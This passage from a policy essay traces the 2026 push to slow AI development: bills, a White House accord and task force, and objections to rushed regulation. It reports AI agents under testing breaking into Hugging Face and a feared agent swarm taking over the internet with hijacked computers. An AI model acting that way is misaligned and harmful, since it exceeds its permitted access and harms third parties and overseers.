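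Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expected AI regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, where countries cooperate but weapons still spread, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

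They were asking whether restraint could hold for several decades. Delaying or slowing a takeoff requires rules that last only months or years, while few companies can afford the research, so defection is a smaller problem. Their argument applies fully to preventing a takeoff permanently. They also allowed that large, visible failures of AI systems might scare people into action, which is partly what happened in 2026.

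### The reaction in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of the month, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had signed the letter asking for ways to pace AI. The AI Futures Project published its first proposals for US limits on 5 August.

Later that month, Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause and to remind them of their promises to stop if AI became too dangerous. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI locked down its new model, Astra, but wasn't interested in an extended pause.

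In September, the calls for a slowdown reached the top of the industry and the government. Amodei wrote that he had been persuaded by the growing role of AI in building its successors and by the Hugging Face break-in. By mid-September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

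The White House chose a quicker and softer approach. On 29 September, it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October, the task force had started work and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

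On 3 December, the task force and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). It could weaken the balancing loop if voters and legislators think the companies have already dealt with the problem.

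Governments have not reacted as fast as AI advances so far. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in. Two days later, Larsen and Dean published their plan for a research compute cap, and Amodei set out principles for legislation on 30 November. Members of Congress released two new bills in the first week of December, and California legislators followed on 7 December with SB 27 and the rest of their package.

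*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new federal bills go further than earlier ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing them. Officials could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months.

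The next table shows the time from 28 July, when news of the employees' letter broke, to each of these responses. The last column shows how much METR's time horizon would grow in that time if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Response | Earliest date | Time since the letter | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | 31 December 2026 | 5 months | 2.7-fold |
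| SB 27's limits, if legislators pass it as an urgency measure | 1 April 2027 | 8 months | 4.8-fold |
| An ordinary California law passed in 2027 | January 2028 | 17 months | 27-fold |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, if it became law on 1 July 2027 | January 2029 | 29 months | about 275-fold |

Politicians have reacted quickly by their own standards, since it usually takes longer than five months to get from an incident to detailed bills. But the binding responses still look slow compared with AI progress. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Only the first two responses in the table could start before that period ends in September 2027, and the first is voluntary. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, the SAFE AI Act's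 main measures would probably come more than a year after the first Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Shortening the delay

Most of the delay now comes from turning public pressure into law, not from a lack of public concern. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But legislators can't infer from general support for guardrails where to set a research cap.

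Congress could organise itself to act faster. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Senator Elissa Slotkin has a similar idea, modelled on the committee that Congress set up in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Three House members are also starting a bipartisan caucus on AI safety. A committee could save months of drafting, but both chambers would still have to pass any bill, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto.

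Giving officials powers in advance would speed up every later response, as it did for the nuclear regulator in 1979. The emergency power to order a halt is therefore the best-timed part of the SAFE AI Act, because the commerce secretary would receive it almost immediately. If AI progress doubled every 11 days, even officials with that power would have about two weeks to notice the problem and act. At that speed, a limit would have to be in force already or tighten automatically.

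### The case against a fast response

Opponents worry that a law passed in a hurry would do more harm than good. Supporters of pacing accept that AI has great benefits. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, many people could die because of a year's delay.

Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI would advance without a limit. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wants only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz thinks that many opponents want about the same pace but don't expect AI to exceed it. If they are right, a limit set above today's pace would have almost no downside, because it would never apply. A 15% research cap starting in January 2027 would have drawbacks even if no takeoff was coming.

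Another objection is that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to control. In *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* (about 2024), Pethokoukis relayed law professor Eric Goldman's warning that high compliance costs would drive out small companies, the survivors would become more powerful, and governments would respond with still more rules. In December 2026, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

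The charge fits some proposals better than others. A licence for every advanced model could keep newcomers out, because large companies can more easily afford the lawyers. SB 27's cap and waiting period, however, would slow only the largest developers. Amodei's interest in such rules is a reason for legislators to get advice from people with no stake in the companies, though it doesn't make the rules bad.

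Antitrust law limits what companies can do while they wait for legislation, because an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public calls for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Hammond suggests using a section of the Defense Production Act that can protect voluntary agreements from antitrust claims, so that companies could share safety practices and follow a common procedure for delays. A binding law avoids the problem because companies can obey it without agreeing with each other, but it takes longer than a voluntary agreement.

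Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people have not even agreed on what pacing means, so supporters can promise benefits that their preferred rule would not bring, and opponents can attack rules that nobody has proposed. The December bills have made the idea more concrete, but how much SB 27 would slow AI depends largely on numbers the bill leaves blank.

Leicht nevertheless expects governments to try to slow AI soon, whether or not they have a good method. After another serious incident, frightened politicians might shut down one or two developers, ban new models or order companies to use all their chips for customers. Some of these measures could stop the software loop more completely than any careful proposal, but they would also do much more harm. Leicht therefore thinks that even people who want rapid progress should help prepare a moderate limit now.
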